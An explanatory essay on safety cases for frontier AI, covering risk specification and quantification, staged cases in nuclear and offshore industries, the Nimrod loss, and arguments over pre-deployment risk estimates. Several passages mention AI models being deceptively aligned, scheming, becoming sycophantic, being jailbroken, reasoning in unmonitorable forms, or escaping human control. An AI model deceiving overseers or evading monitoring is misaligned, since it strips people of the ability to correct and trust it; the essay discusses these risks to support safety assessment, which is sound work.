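# When AI developers must specify and quantify risk: safety cases before deployment

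## What a safety case is and what it means to specify a risk

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The company that builds or operates the system usually writes it before a major decision, such as whether to start up a plant or release a product. A reviewer then looks for weaknesses, and the decision-makers, such as a board of directors or a regulator, weigh the case before deciding. Operators in nuclear power, offshore energy, aviation and rail have used safety cases for decades. Since 2024, researchers, governments and some AI companies have tried to apply the practice to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

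Applying safety cases to AI raises a problem of timing. An aircraft maker knows before the first passenger boards what people will use the aircraft for and most of the ways it can fail. The developer of a general-purpose model knows much less, because people will use the model for purposes the company never listed. How much of the risk must the developer name, describe and quantify before deployment, and how much can wait? The question is hard partly because "assessing" a risk covers at least four separate activities, and a developer can do some of them long before the others.

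### From nuclear plants to AI models

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Companies in much of energy, petrochemicals and transport traditionally assured safety by following specific design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave companies little reason to think through the dangers of their own systems, and safety cases emerged as the alternative, as *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains. The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 made safety cases compulsory for British offshore energy. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do, and critics have complained for years that they create false assurance.

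The idea reached frontier AI in 2024. In *Safety Cases* (2024), published in March, Clymer and colleagues catalogued the arguments a developer might use, but conceded that justifying the safety of AI systems was "still far from a settled science". In October, Buhl and colleagues described how companies and regulators could use such cases. The UK's AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, made safety cases a research programme. In the programme's founding statement, *Safety cases at AISI*, the institute acknowledged that nobody could yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the day, and proposed partial "sketches" in the meantime. In a later post, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote that the institute still did not know which notation suits frontier AI, how to quantify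 confidence in an argument, how far arguments and test results generalise, or how to specify the top claim, whose wording determines what the evidence has to show.

### How claims, arguments and evidence fit together

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope specifies the system and the conditions under which the argument holds. The objectives define "safe enough", the arguments are the reasons to think the system meets them, and the evidence supports the arguments. Reviewers start by assuming the system is unsafe, so good test results and proof that the developer followed its own procedures are not enough on their own. The safety case must also include an argument for why they imply an acceptable outcome.

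*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) outlines a possible safety case for cyberattacks. Its top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody can test that directly, so the paper breaks it down in two ways. Decomposition splits a claim into parts. For example, the model poses no unacceptable risk overall if it poses none in each of several attack scenarios. Substitution replaces a claim with a similar one that is easier to check, such as replacing "the model is poor at finding software vulnerabilities" with "the model fails a set of vulnerability-finding exercises". Repeated often enough, these steps lead from "the AI system cannot uplift cyberattackers", which is too vague to prove, to a claim that a test result can support or refute, namely that the model scored no higher than a junior security worker on a named set of tasks.

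Decomposition works only if the list of scenarios covers everything important, and substitution works only if the exercises resemble real attacks. The writer of the case has to state these conditions as side-claims and defend them. The writer also records known ways the argument could fail, called "defeaters". For example, Goemans and colleagues include the possibility that evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks that the model does badly at. Even with an accurate score, a case can be worthless if nobody described the attack that actually happens.

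### The vocabulary of risk

Suppose a developer has a model that writes fluent email and competent code and might help a novice attack a company's network. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft technical standards, provides the usual terms for describing such a risk.

A hazard is a potential source of harm, in this case the model's ability to help with deception and intrusion. A hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, here the novice using the model to get into a firm's email. Feakins and colleagues point out that AI researchers tend to use "threat model" for roughly the same thing. Risk is the probability that the harm occurs, combined with its severity. The probability depends partly on the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm, so the same model poses a smaller risk to a firm whose clerk telephones suppliers before changing their bank details.

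Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or closing abusers' accounts. It is almost never zero. The guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and warns that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards.

### Identifying, specifying, quantifying and accepting

Identifying a risk means noticing it and listing it. Specifying it means stating who or what could cause which harm to whom, by what steps and under what conditions, precisely enough that evidence could count for or against it. Quantifying it means giving a number or range for its probability and severity, with the uncertainty stated. Accepting it means deciding, by some rule, that the residual risk is tolerable. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for complying with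 the EU's AI Act, has separate measures for listing risks, writing scenarios, estimating probability and severity, and judging acceptability.

For the novice and the company network, the statement of the risk might pass through these versions:

- Vague: "The model could help inexperienced people carry out cyberattacks."
- Specified: "An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 uses the model to research a small firm, write phishing emails that open an employee's mailbox, and alter the bank details on a genuine invoice, so that the payment goes to the attacker."
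- Quantified: "Without safeguards, the model would raise yearly losses from this kind of attack from about $20 million to about $45 million, with a 90% range for the higher figure of $25 million to $110 million."

The specified version follows one of the nine scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). Each scenario combines an actor, a target and a vector, which is the sequence of steps by which the attack does its damage. Similar attacks have happened without AI. In one, a man redirected $470,000 worth of invoices by posing as a construction company worker. The dollar figures in the quantified version are invented.

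The vague statement is useless as a claim in a safety case because it can hardly turn out false. With the specified one, evaluators can see what to test and which tests do not exist. The invoice fraud depends on fooling an employee, but Murray and colleagues had no suitable benchmark for social engineering and had to use scores on hacking exercises and real software vulnerabilities instead. In ISO's general vocabulary for risk management, reproduced for the drilling industry on the IADC Lexicon's *Risk Owner* page, the product of this work is called a "risk description" and usually contains sources, events, causes and consequences.

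Specifying a risk also means leaving scenarios out, and careful researchers differ on which to exclude. Murray and colleagues dropped scenarios in which hobbyists attack critical infrastructure because they judged that hobbyists are generally unable to do so. Goemans and colleagues used almost the same scenario as their worked example, with a technical non-expert looking for vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. They wanted the least demanding form of each danger, reasoning that a model that cannot help with the easy version is unlikely to be of high concern elsewhere. Both choices are defensible, but a scenario excluded at this stage is not quantified later, and a reader who sees only the final estimate will not know it is missing.

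Quantifying the invoice fraud takes four factors, which Murray and colleagues use for all nine of their scenarios. Multiplied together they give an expected yearly loss:

| Factor (invented figures) | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 15 |
| Probability that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% |
| Damage per successful attack | $50,000 | $50,000 |
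| Expected loss per year | $20 million | $45 million |

The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of each step, because the attacker has to get through all of them. If 20% of phishing attempts fool someone, 40% of those open a useful mailbox, and 25% of altered invoices get paid, the result is 2%. Better emails that raise the first figure to 30% bring the result to 3%. The difference between the columns, $25 million a year, is the marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds to existing invoice fraud. This calculation assumes that attackers have full use of the model's abilities, as Murray and colleagues also do. If refusals and account closures removed four fifths of the increase, the residual risk would be $5 million a year. Real estimates are ranges based on expert judgement and simulation, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact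 figures for now.

Specifying a risk is useful even without this arithmetic. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that laying out a scenario step by step shows where a safeguard could block the attack and where more testing would reduce uncertainty the most. Adding numbers then makes it possible to compare the risk with others and to make predictions that can be proved wrong. If a risk model predicts ten times the damage and yearly losses don't change, the risk model needs revising.

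Researchers disagree, even with their own collaborators, about whether a safety case should contain such numbers. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues defines unacceptable risk as a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. A month later, Goemans and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on that sketch, kept their threshold qualitative because tying test results to a numerical limit would suggest a rigour that the field did not have. Their objection is strong for the one-in-ten-million figure, since no score on a set of hacking exercises comes close to supporting it. It is weaker for rougher estimates of common, well-recorded crimes like invoice fraud.

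Measurement alone cannot determine whether a risk is acceptable. Somebody has to decide whether an extra $5 million a year in stolen payments is tolerable, given the model's benefits. Safety engineers call the person or body responsible for that decision the risk owner. Goemans and colleagues treat the question of what standard the owner should use as a normative one outside their template.

### When each act can happen

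The four acts have a natural order, but their timing can vary. A company can write its rule for acceptance before training begins and apply it a year later. Quantification can also come before the model exists. Murray and colleagues had experts estimate how much help attackers would get from AI that solves benchmark tasks beyond the reach of existing systems, so that developers would have a provisional estimate when a new model reaches that score. Specification sometimes comes last. Goemans and colleagues doubt that anyone can describe wholly new forms of cyberattack in advance, so their template relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. They list an obvious defeater, which is that the harm may arrive faster than the response. A developer can also accept a risk without quantifying it, since the European code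 allows an estimate as plain as "moderate".

An assessment could fall due at any of five points.

- Before training, the developer decides whether to build the model at all. It has nothing to test yet, but it can list risks, write scenarios and extrapolate from earlier models.
- During training, it decides whether to continue and what to change. Buhl and colleagues recommend sketching the safety case at this stage and using the sketch to choose safeguards, such as filtering the training data. Signatories of the European code run lighter tests at trigger points, for example after a given amount of computation.
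- Before internal deployment, it decides whether its own staff may use the model for real work. The novice has no access yet, so invoice fraud hardly matters here. Theft of the model, or damage the model does while working on the company's systems, matters more.
- Before external deployment, it decides whether to let outsiders in, the novice included. The European code requires a full assessment by this point at the latest. If the developer publishes the model for download, nobody can effectively recall it, and Goemans and colleagues accordingly ask for more foresight in such cases.
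- After release, it decides whether to keep the model available and on what terms. Real use now supplies evidence. If the safety case gave a success rate for refusals, the developer can check it, and a new jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safeguards) can be a reason to reopen the case.

Companies can add their own decision gates. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a worked safety case for a coding agent at a firm named RobotCorp, which is deciding whether to fund further work. The claim is therefore only that someone could make the case for deployment once the planned controls exist and if the evidence comes in as hoped. Many of the safety cases that AI researchers have sketched deal only with release, and Feakins and colleagues consider that too late to start a safety case.

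## Specifying risks during development or at release

Feakins and colleagues, who study safety cases at the University of York, argue that AI safety cases start too late, and that AI researchers have borrowed the name and the basic idea but left out most of the method. In the typical AI safety case sketch, a developer trains a model, tests it for dangerous abilities, and argues that it is safe to release because the tests found none. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case with the first design and maintain it until they retire the system.

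Clymer, Buhl and their co-authors justify safety cases for AI by pointing to the industries that already use them. Critics argue that this precedent only applies if AI researchers also adopt those industries' techniques. In those industries, a safety case follows a long process of risk management in which engineers list the hazards, remove the ones they can, reduce the rest and record each choice. The case then explains why those choices make the system acceptably safe. AI researchers mostly skip this process, the critics say. Clymer and colleagues, for example, focus on deployment decisions and tie each case to a "deployment window". The critics conclude that AI researchers should either adopt the whole method or stop appealing to precedent and find another name for evidence collected at release.

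The main comparison is with aircraft. An aeroplane is safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout its development that lowered the chance of physical harm, not because it passed its tests. Manufacturers do test, for instance, what happens when a bird hits a propeller, but such tests are one step in a long argument for the aeroplane's safety. Without the design decisions, a clean test record is much weaker evidence, because it covers only the conditions the testers thought to try.

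Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety case to illustrate their alternative. Its top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They place two hazardous events under that claim: the model helps someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or it is deceptively aligned, meaning it behaves well in training while pursuing other aims. For each event, they separate the controls applied during development, at deployment and after deployment, and every control needs its own evidence.

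They trace the weapons risk to the model's training data, which covers related topics and is too vast for anyone to remove all of that material. The developer therefore trains the model on human ratings of its answers. Because that method is imperfect, the developer adds deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to reason about written safety rules before it replies. A risk owner then has to accept the remaining risks, including the risk that training on human ratings can make a model more sycophantic, or prone to telling users what they want to hear.

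This example supports the charge less well than the aircraft example does. Feakins and colleagues fill the evidence slots with published research, not results from a particular model, so nobody can judge whether the controls would be enough. Even the evidence for decisions made in development consists of test results. They cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which deliberative alignment cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%, as measured by testing models after training. AI developers can't yet calculate a model's tendency to deceive before training it, whereas aircraft engineers can calculate the load on a wing before anyone builds it.

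### Staged safety cases in nuclear power and offshore energy

A British nuclear operator writes a series of safety cases. Its site licence requires adequate documents justifying safety before it builds, commissions, modifies or decommissions a plant, as well as a safety case for operating it. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, in *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), does not fix the number of reports or their titles. It expects the operator to propose a sequence, with hold points where the regulator must give permission before work continues. For something as complex as a power station, the sequence might look like this:

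| Stage | Typical report | What the operator has to specify or show |
|---|---|---|
| Early design | Preliminary safety report | The design philosophy, the options and the reasons for the choice, any novel features, and how the plant is likely to meet its safety criteria |
| Before construction | Pre-construction safety report | The detailed design, normally frozen; what each safety system must do and how reliably; the design codes; any confirmatory work still outstanding |
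| Before operation | Pre-commissioning and pre-operational reports | That the plant as built meets the criteria, with operating procedures and a programme of tests to prove each safety claim about the equipment |
| Operation | Station safety case | The limits of safe operation, and that risks are as low as reasonably practicable |

By design, a preliminary case contains little evidence and is mostly "a statement of future intent, claims and principles". The evidence can come later, but it must come before the decision it bears on. Before construction starts, the operator must have done enough analysis to prove that it can run the plant safely, because changing a design on paper is much easier than changing a building. The operator can carry an open question from one report to the next, at increasing risk of trouble with the regulator, but it must resolve every question of nuclear safety by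 the end of commissioning. The regulator's list of common faults includes cases that defer unsolved problems to a "forward action plan" with uncertain dates.

Operators often commission a plant in two stages, first without nuclear material, when the only dangers are those of any industrial site, and then with it. This lets engineers learn how the real plant behaves before it can release radiation. Testing a new AI model in a sealed environment, before staff or customers can use it, serves a similar purpose.

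Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal by researchers at the AI Security Institute for a separate "pretraining safety case", because they think splitting up a safety case neglects the whole. The nuclear example suggests that this worry is overstated. Nuclear operators routinely split their safety cases by stage, and the regulator lets them decide whether to combine stages. But in each report, they must resolve or explicitly carry forward any issues left open in the previous one, and consider the later stages, including decommissioning.

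The law sets the stages for oil and gas platforms. *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* replaced earlier versions of the 1992 rules and require two main submissions for a new production platform. The operator first sends a design notification, which it must do before submitting its plan for developing the field and early enough to take account of the regulator's comments in the design. The schedule to the regulations lists the contents, including the design process from the initial concept onwards, the chosen design in relation to the major hazard scenarios, the main features that control risk, and a summary of the other options considered. To complete this document honestly, an operator has to consider hazards such as explosions before the design is finished.

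The operator must then submit the safety case itself at least six months before operation, and may not operate the platform until the regulator has accepted it. The case must show that the operator has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed the likelihood and consequences of each, and taken suitable measures or arranged to take them. It has to cover these matters only as far as the operator can reasonably be expected to address them when it submits the case. The law therefore allows gaps in knowledge that nobody could yet have filled, and the regulator judges whether a gap is of that kind.

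The provision on mobile installations, such as drilling rigs, is the most relevant to general-purpose AI. A rig moves from job to job, and its owner does not know in advance everything clients will hire it for. The regulations require the owner to identify the major hazards for all operations the rig can perform. This works because a rig can do only a limited number of things. A developer could apply the same principle to a language model, but the list of things the model can do would have no obvious end.

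### The Nimrod safety case

The usual example of a safety case that came decades late is the one for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft built in the 1960s. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe at about 400 degrees, in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The original design and later modifications had created the danger, and nobody had treated fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s as a warning.

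The aircraft did have a safety case, which its manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team produced between 2001 and 2005 at a cost of more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called the safety case a "lamentable job from start to finish". His later speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), described how officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. About 40% of the risks were still open or without proper mitigation, including the one that destroyed XV230. None of the engineers or crew at the Nimrod's base had helped to write the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

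A late safety case can still work, and Haddon-Cave did not blame the Nimrod case's failure on its lateness. In the review's summary, reprinted in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, he called the exercise the best opportunity to catch design flaws that had lain dormant for years. He concluded that if the people who prepared it had taken proper care, they would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss.

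Writing the Nimrod's safety case late made a bad one more likely, mainly because everyone involved already assumed the aircraft was safe. It had flown for 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork. A developer whose model has been on sale for six months without a disaster could reason the same way from a much shorter record.

Haddon-Cave agreed with two York engineers, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, that if nobody wrote a safety case during development, trying to "reverse engineer" it later does more harm than good. The result is an archaeological exercise in old design documents. They advised starting from the system as it is now, identifying its hazards and their causes, checking which controls are inadequate, and deciding what to fix first. An AI developer with a finished model and no early case should therefore look for dangers in that model rather than write a retrospective account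 of why it chose the training data, which would be worth very little.

### Confirmation bias and its remedies

The Nimrod safety case was written to show that the aircraft was safe, and on paper it did. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, considers this a general weakness of the method. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she warned of confirmation bias, the habit of seeking evidence for a conclusion already reached and overlooking evidence against it. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) pairs this warning with her criticism of after-the-fact assurance. The two are closely related, because an engineer who finds a flaw in a finished product, rather than in a design that can still be redrawn, has to tell the company to rebuild it and so has a strong incentive to look for an argument that it doesn't need rebuilding. Kelly calls the result an "apologetic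 safety case", a term Haddon-Cave repeats, in which a system that doesn't quite work as intended is said to be acceptable because of something else.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a similar objection to safety cases for AI in a 2025 essay. According to Feakins and colleagues, he argued that they have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk from the start of development, and that Greenblatt's criticism fits the AI version better than the original. Earlier work partly supports this. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) rejected the idea that engineers only produce safety cases at the end of development. But they found the worry about confirmation bias credible, so starting early evidently does not resolve it.

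As a remedy, Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", which would argue that the risks are under control and point out where they are not. These would be short, and the people who fly and maintain the aircraft would help write them. Clymer and colleagues later suggested that reviewers of AI systems look at a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

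Another remedy is to leave the developer's case as it is and have someone else challenge it. Peter Wilkinson, who spent ten years regulating the North Sea industry, accepts Leveson's point about bias in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* and explains that it is why British and Australian regulators put so much emphasis on rigorous challenge. He does not accept her claim that offshore oil, which had adopted safety cases, had much higher accident rates, and he could find no source for it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation has its inspectors ask whether a case addresses the relevant counter-claims.

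The AI Security Institute wants the same for AI, with people writing "countercases" and red teams (hired attackers) trying to break the safeguards. It adds that a red team's failure to break the safeguards is reassuring only if the team was capable and had good reason to try, so the developer needs to argue that both were true.

Outside challenge looks like the more promising of these remedies, because a new title doesn't change who benefits from the conclusion. It works better before training, when critics who see the plans can still get the developer to change them. Once the model is finished, they can do little more than ask for more safeguards or a delay.

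### What a developer can settle before training

AI researchers reasonably object to demands for early safety cases because nobody fully knows what a model can do until it exists. The AI Security Institute concedes that anyone writing a full case today for much more advanced models would have to assume the results of experiments that nobody has run. Some uncertainty remains after training. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for frontier systems, because what a model can do depends on how people prompt it, which tools they connect and what software they build around it. Even Feakins and colleagues admit that it is unclear which hazardous events belong on the list.

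An early hazard list for a model will therefore be incomplete, but that is a poor reason not to write one. Early nuclear reports are incomplete too, and the offshore rules explicitly excuse operators for omitting what they could not yet address. Emergent abilities also explain only some of the gaps in AI developers' lists, since Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios at all.

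The reply is a good argument against copying the nuclear stages outright. Later nuclear reports mainly add evidence about dangers the designers had already named, since they knew from the start that a reactor could release radiation. Later stages of a model's development can add new dangers. A developer also cannot meet the pre-construction standard, which would require it to prove before training that it will be able to operate the finished model safely. It could reasonably promise, at most, to list the hazards it can foresee, say which test results would change its plans, and revisit the list after training.

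Other things don't depend on knowing the model's abilities, and a developer can settle them first.

Training data is the clearest case for specifying risks during development. Feakins and colleagues point to research on filtering out material about weapons before training begins. The filter will miss some of it, as their example assumes, but a developer that considers filtering only at release must either retrain the model or rely on it to refuse requests for that material.

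Architecture is similar, and may matter more. Most current reasoning models write out intermediate steps in text, which people and monitoring software can read. Researchers have experimented with designs that reason in a form nobody can read, and these may perform better. Feakins and colleagues want managers to weigh the possible gain in performance against the loss of monitoring before they develop such a model. At release, a company would have to either accept that loss or discard an expensive model, and most would probably keep the model.

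Ziosi and colleagues follow the standard practice of setting the rule for accepting residual risk in the planning stage, before anyone has identified any risks. A company can decide what probability of a thousand deaths is too high without information about a particular model, and needs that information only to work out whether the model meets the limit. If it waits for the test results, it can choose a limit that its model already meets. The Office for Nuclear Regulation makes a similar complaint about operators who make a decision first and add the argument that risks are as low as practicable at the end.

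### Safety cases that change over time

If early lists of risks are bound to be incomplete, the obvious compromise is for developers to keep updating the safety case. Feakins and colleagues call safety cases "dynamic documents", citing an earlier paper on dynamic safety cases that Habli co-wrote, and they criticise Clymer and colleagues for suggesting that good arguments might become fixed standards. In his Nimrod review, Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases sat on shelves and described the aircraft as designed, without accounting for how it had aged.

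"Dynamic" can mean two different things, however, and much of the disagreement about timing depends on which one a developer has in mind. One is that the case changes before the system does, as under the offshore regulations. The operator must review its case thoroughly at least every five years and revise it for any material change, such as moving a platform to a new location. If a revision makes a material change, the operator normally sends it to the regulator three months ahead, and it has no effect until the regulator accepts it. The regulator can also order revisions. If it does not accept the revised version, it can suspend the whole case, and the platform must then stop operating.

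A developer may also run the system while still working out the remaining risks. The cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues partly does this, because it relies on monitoring after release. This is deferred analysis, whatever the document is called. It may be unavoidable for some risks, but an offshore operator that proposed to discover major accident hazards by watching for them would not get its safety case accepted unless it could show that nobody could reasonably have addressed them sooner.

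Buhl and colleagues sketch a middle option. Their example includes a buffer for improvements after release: a year's worth of expected gains from better prompting and from scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, plus the gains from further training beyond 10% of the original computation. Once the model exceeds the buffer, the developer must write a new safety case. A major advantage of this approach is that the developer states in advance what would make the old case invalid. But the developer must also forecast a year of progress and notice when the forecast has failed, which is hard because many of the improvements will come from customers whose software the developer never sees.

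## Arguments for and against requiring risk estimates before deployment

A developer can list its hazards early, as British nuclear and offshore operators must, without quantifying them. Requiring it to estimate the risks before release is more controversial, because the estimate may be higher than the company would like.

Supporters of requiring risk estimates before deployment argue that deployment is partly irreversible and that every decision to deploy accepts some level of risk, which outsiders cannot criticise if the company never states it. They add that once a model is on sale, commercial pressure favours keeping it there. Those who would allow the estimate to come later accept most of these points, but reply that the numbers would be unreliable, that some of the evidence only appears once the model is in use, and that delaying deployment can also do harm.

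### The case for estimating first

Collman, Rogero and Brewer (2025) make the argument at length in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They believe that building superintelligent AI with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster. They reviewed the safety frameworks in which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe how they will handle catastrophic risks. None of the five companies had stated how much residual risk it would accept or described a process for estimating that risk.

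Collman and colleagues want each developer to estimate its total risk, the reliability of its safeguards, and how often its tests would miss a dangerous ability or raise a false alarm. They also want the developer to state how much residual risk it will accept and explain how it reached each figure. The total must include dangers nobody has thought of. They compare frontier development to crossing a minefield, where you should avoid the mines you detect but also allow for those your detector misses. They accept that a number for unknown dangers can only be a guess, provided the developer updates it as it learns more.

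Supporters of the requirement argue that the worst outcome could be irreversible. Drivers went without the three-point seat belt for more than fifty years after mass-produced cars arrived, and society could absorb the deaths while it learned, but nobody would be left to learn from human extinction. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article from October 2026, makes a similar argument about legal remedies, which is that insurance, bonds and compensation funds work only if somebody can pay for the harm afterwards. Both arguments concern irreversible harm rather than irreversible release. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, but it can't undo what a user has already done with it.

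The premise that every deployment accepts some risk is hard to dispute. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone will acquire a biological weapon with its model's help. The company accepts that increase whether or not it calculates it.

Collman and colleagues use persuasion as an example of an unstated risk level. Anthropic wrote in its March 2025 framework that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but that it didn't yet understand the ability well enough to make commitments about it. In the same document, it promised a compelling case that it had left no substantial threat unevaluated. An outsider can't tell from this whether Anthropic thought the risk was one in a million or one in fifty. If the company had argued that the risk was below a stated percentage, critics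 could have attacked the figure. Companies may well fear such criticism, but Collman and colleagues answer that the purpose of publishing a figure is largely to let critics challenge it.

Critics can also challenge an assessment that has no numbers, but they can't add up its risks. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks tend to accept or reject risks one at a time, often with no stated rule for the total. A developer could accept ten risks that each look small without noticing how large the total is.

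Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, imagines being a chief executive who holds back the next system until the company knows how to control it. "The investors would fire me," he concludes in an interview quoted in Gardels's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*. Fixed costs add to this commercial pressure. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable, according to Common Dreams.

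These pressures also exist before release, so they don't by themselves show that the estimate must come first. Koessler and colleagues point out that these pressures are another reason to set the limit on acceptable risk in advance.

But the same incentives could ruin the estimates. Collman and colleagues suspect that companies avoid an honest accounting of risk because it would reveal that the risk is unacceptable. If they are right, a company required to produce a number would presumably produce a low one. Collman and colleagues would let companies share their figures privately, but only with auditors and regulators who have the skill to recognise a bad estimate and the power to halt the work. Koessler and colleagues suggest having one assessor estimate how much a model helps someone acquire a pathogen and another estimate how much it helps them release it, so that nobody can easily manipulate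 the total. Without an outside check of this kind, requiring estimates would probably achieve little.

### Russell's and Tegmark's calls for a calculated probability

Russell and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, want a numerical estimate of the chance that AI will escape human control or kill everyone, a much larger risk than misuse of one model.

Russell compares AI with nuclear power. In February 2026, he said that European nuclear plants must keep their risk of failure below one in ten million a year, that some AI companies publicly put the risk of extinction at 10–20%, and that engineers at the companies had told him 60 or 70%. He concluded that the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million" (Mint, *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit*, 2026). A few months earlier, in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the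 risks* (2025), he proposed an acceptable chance of extinction between one in 100 million and one in a billion, and called AI systems 100,000 to a million times too dangerous.

The two factors are inconsistent. The nuclear limit is also yearly, while the percentages Russell cites for AI have no stated time period. This sloppiness matters less than it might seem. Even if the 10% figure were ten thousand times too high, the true risk would be one in 100,000, still a thousand times his looser limit.

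A more serious problem is that the percentages are people's opinions about the whole project of building superintelligence, and nobody derived them from the properties of a particular model. A company deciding whether to release a slightly better coding assistant can't use them, because they don't show how much of the risk comes from that assistant.

Tegmark's proposal comes closer to a calculation, because he wants companies to work out the "Compton constant", the probability that superintelligent AI escapes human control. His own estimate is about 90%. PC Gamer quotes him as saying that it isn't enough for companies to "feel good about it". He named the constant after Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project who is said to have supported the first nuclear test in 1945 only after colleagues estimated the chance that it would ignite the atmosphere. Tegmark hopes that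 if several companies agreed on a method and published their results, governments would feel pressure to act.

The Compton story is also a reason for caution about such numbers. *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a news report from May 2025, gives Compton's odds as slightly less than one in three million, from a 1959 interview. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), the paper by Tegmark and three of his students that introduced the constant, gives a bound of about one in 33,000, roughly ninety times higher, and calls the story apocryphal. People evidently can keep repeating a famous number after any record of how it was calculated is lost, so Collman and colleagues have good reason to ask for the calculations as well.

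The paper is more useful on how risk accumulates with repetition. It treats the Compton constant as the chance of failure in a single instance of an oversight scheme, in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. If each instance independently carries a chance p of permanent loss of control, the chance of still having control after n instances is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1% and there is a new instance every month, that chance falls to about 55% after five years. So a developer that estimates the risk of each release separately, and finds each one tolerable, also needs to consider how many releases it plans.

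By September 2026 Russell was arguing that the burden of proof should fall on developers, who could proceed only if they demonstrated safety. LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for companies to slow the improvement of their models, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Russell replied, in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, that this was like driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He read Amodei's essay as also asking for a requirement to demonstrate safety. In an article summarised in InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), he wrote that new aircraft wait for certification, even if it takes more than a year.

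Aircraft makers know what they have to demonstrate, though. In a January 2026 interview with Handelsblatt, *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden*, Russell conceded that "safe" is fairly easy to define for an aeroplane but hard for AI.

### The case for letting estimates wait

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, explains why it is so hard to define the harms that an AI risk estimate should cover. American nuclear regulators estimate the probability of a limited set of events that could damage the reactor core and release radiation. Drug regulators look at effects on health indicators they chose beforehand. AI could in principle automate anything a human mind can do, so its list of possible harms is longer and vaguer.

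To estimate even one risk on the list, such as AI helping someone make a biological weapon, a developer would want to know which weapons and which people to consider, how much a model would help with each step, whether its safeguards would hold, and whether someone could steal the model. Karnofsky thinks developers may not get solid answers until models that clearly pose the danger exist, by which time the risk may already be significant. Mature methods for estimating these risks could take decades to develop, as they did in other industries.

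Some people conclude that AI development should wait for those methods, and others that regulation should wait for them. Karnofsky finds both options unattractive. He would rather companies developed risk management the way they develop products, by publishing a rough version, trying it and improving it. His main example is the if-then commitment, in which a company promises particular safeguards if a model turns out to have a particular ability.

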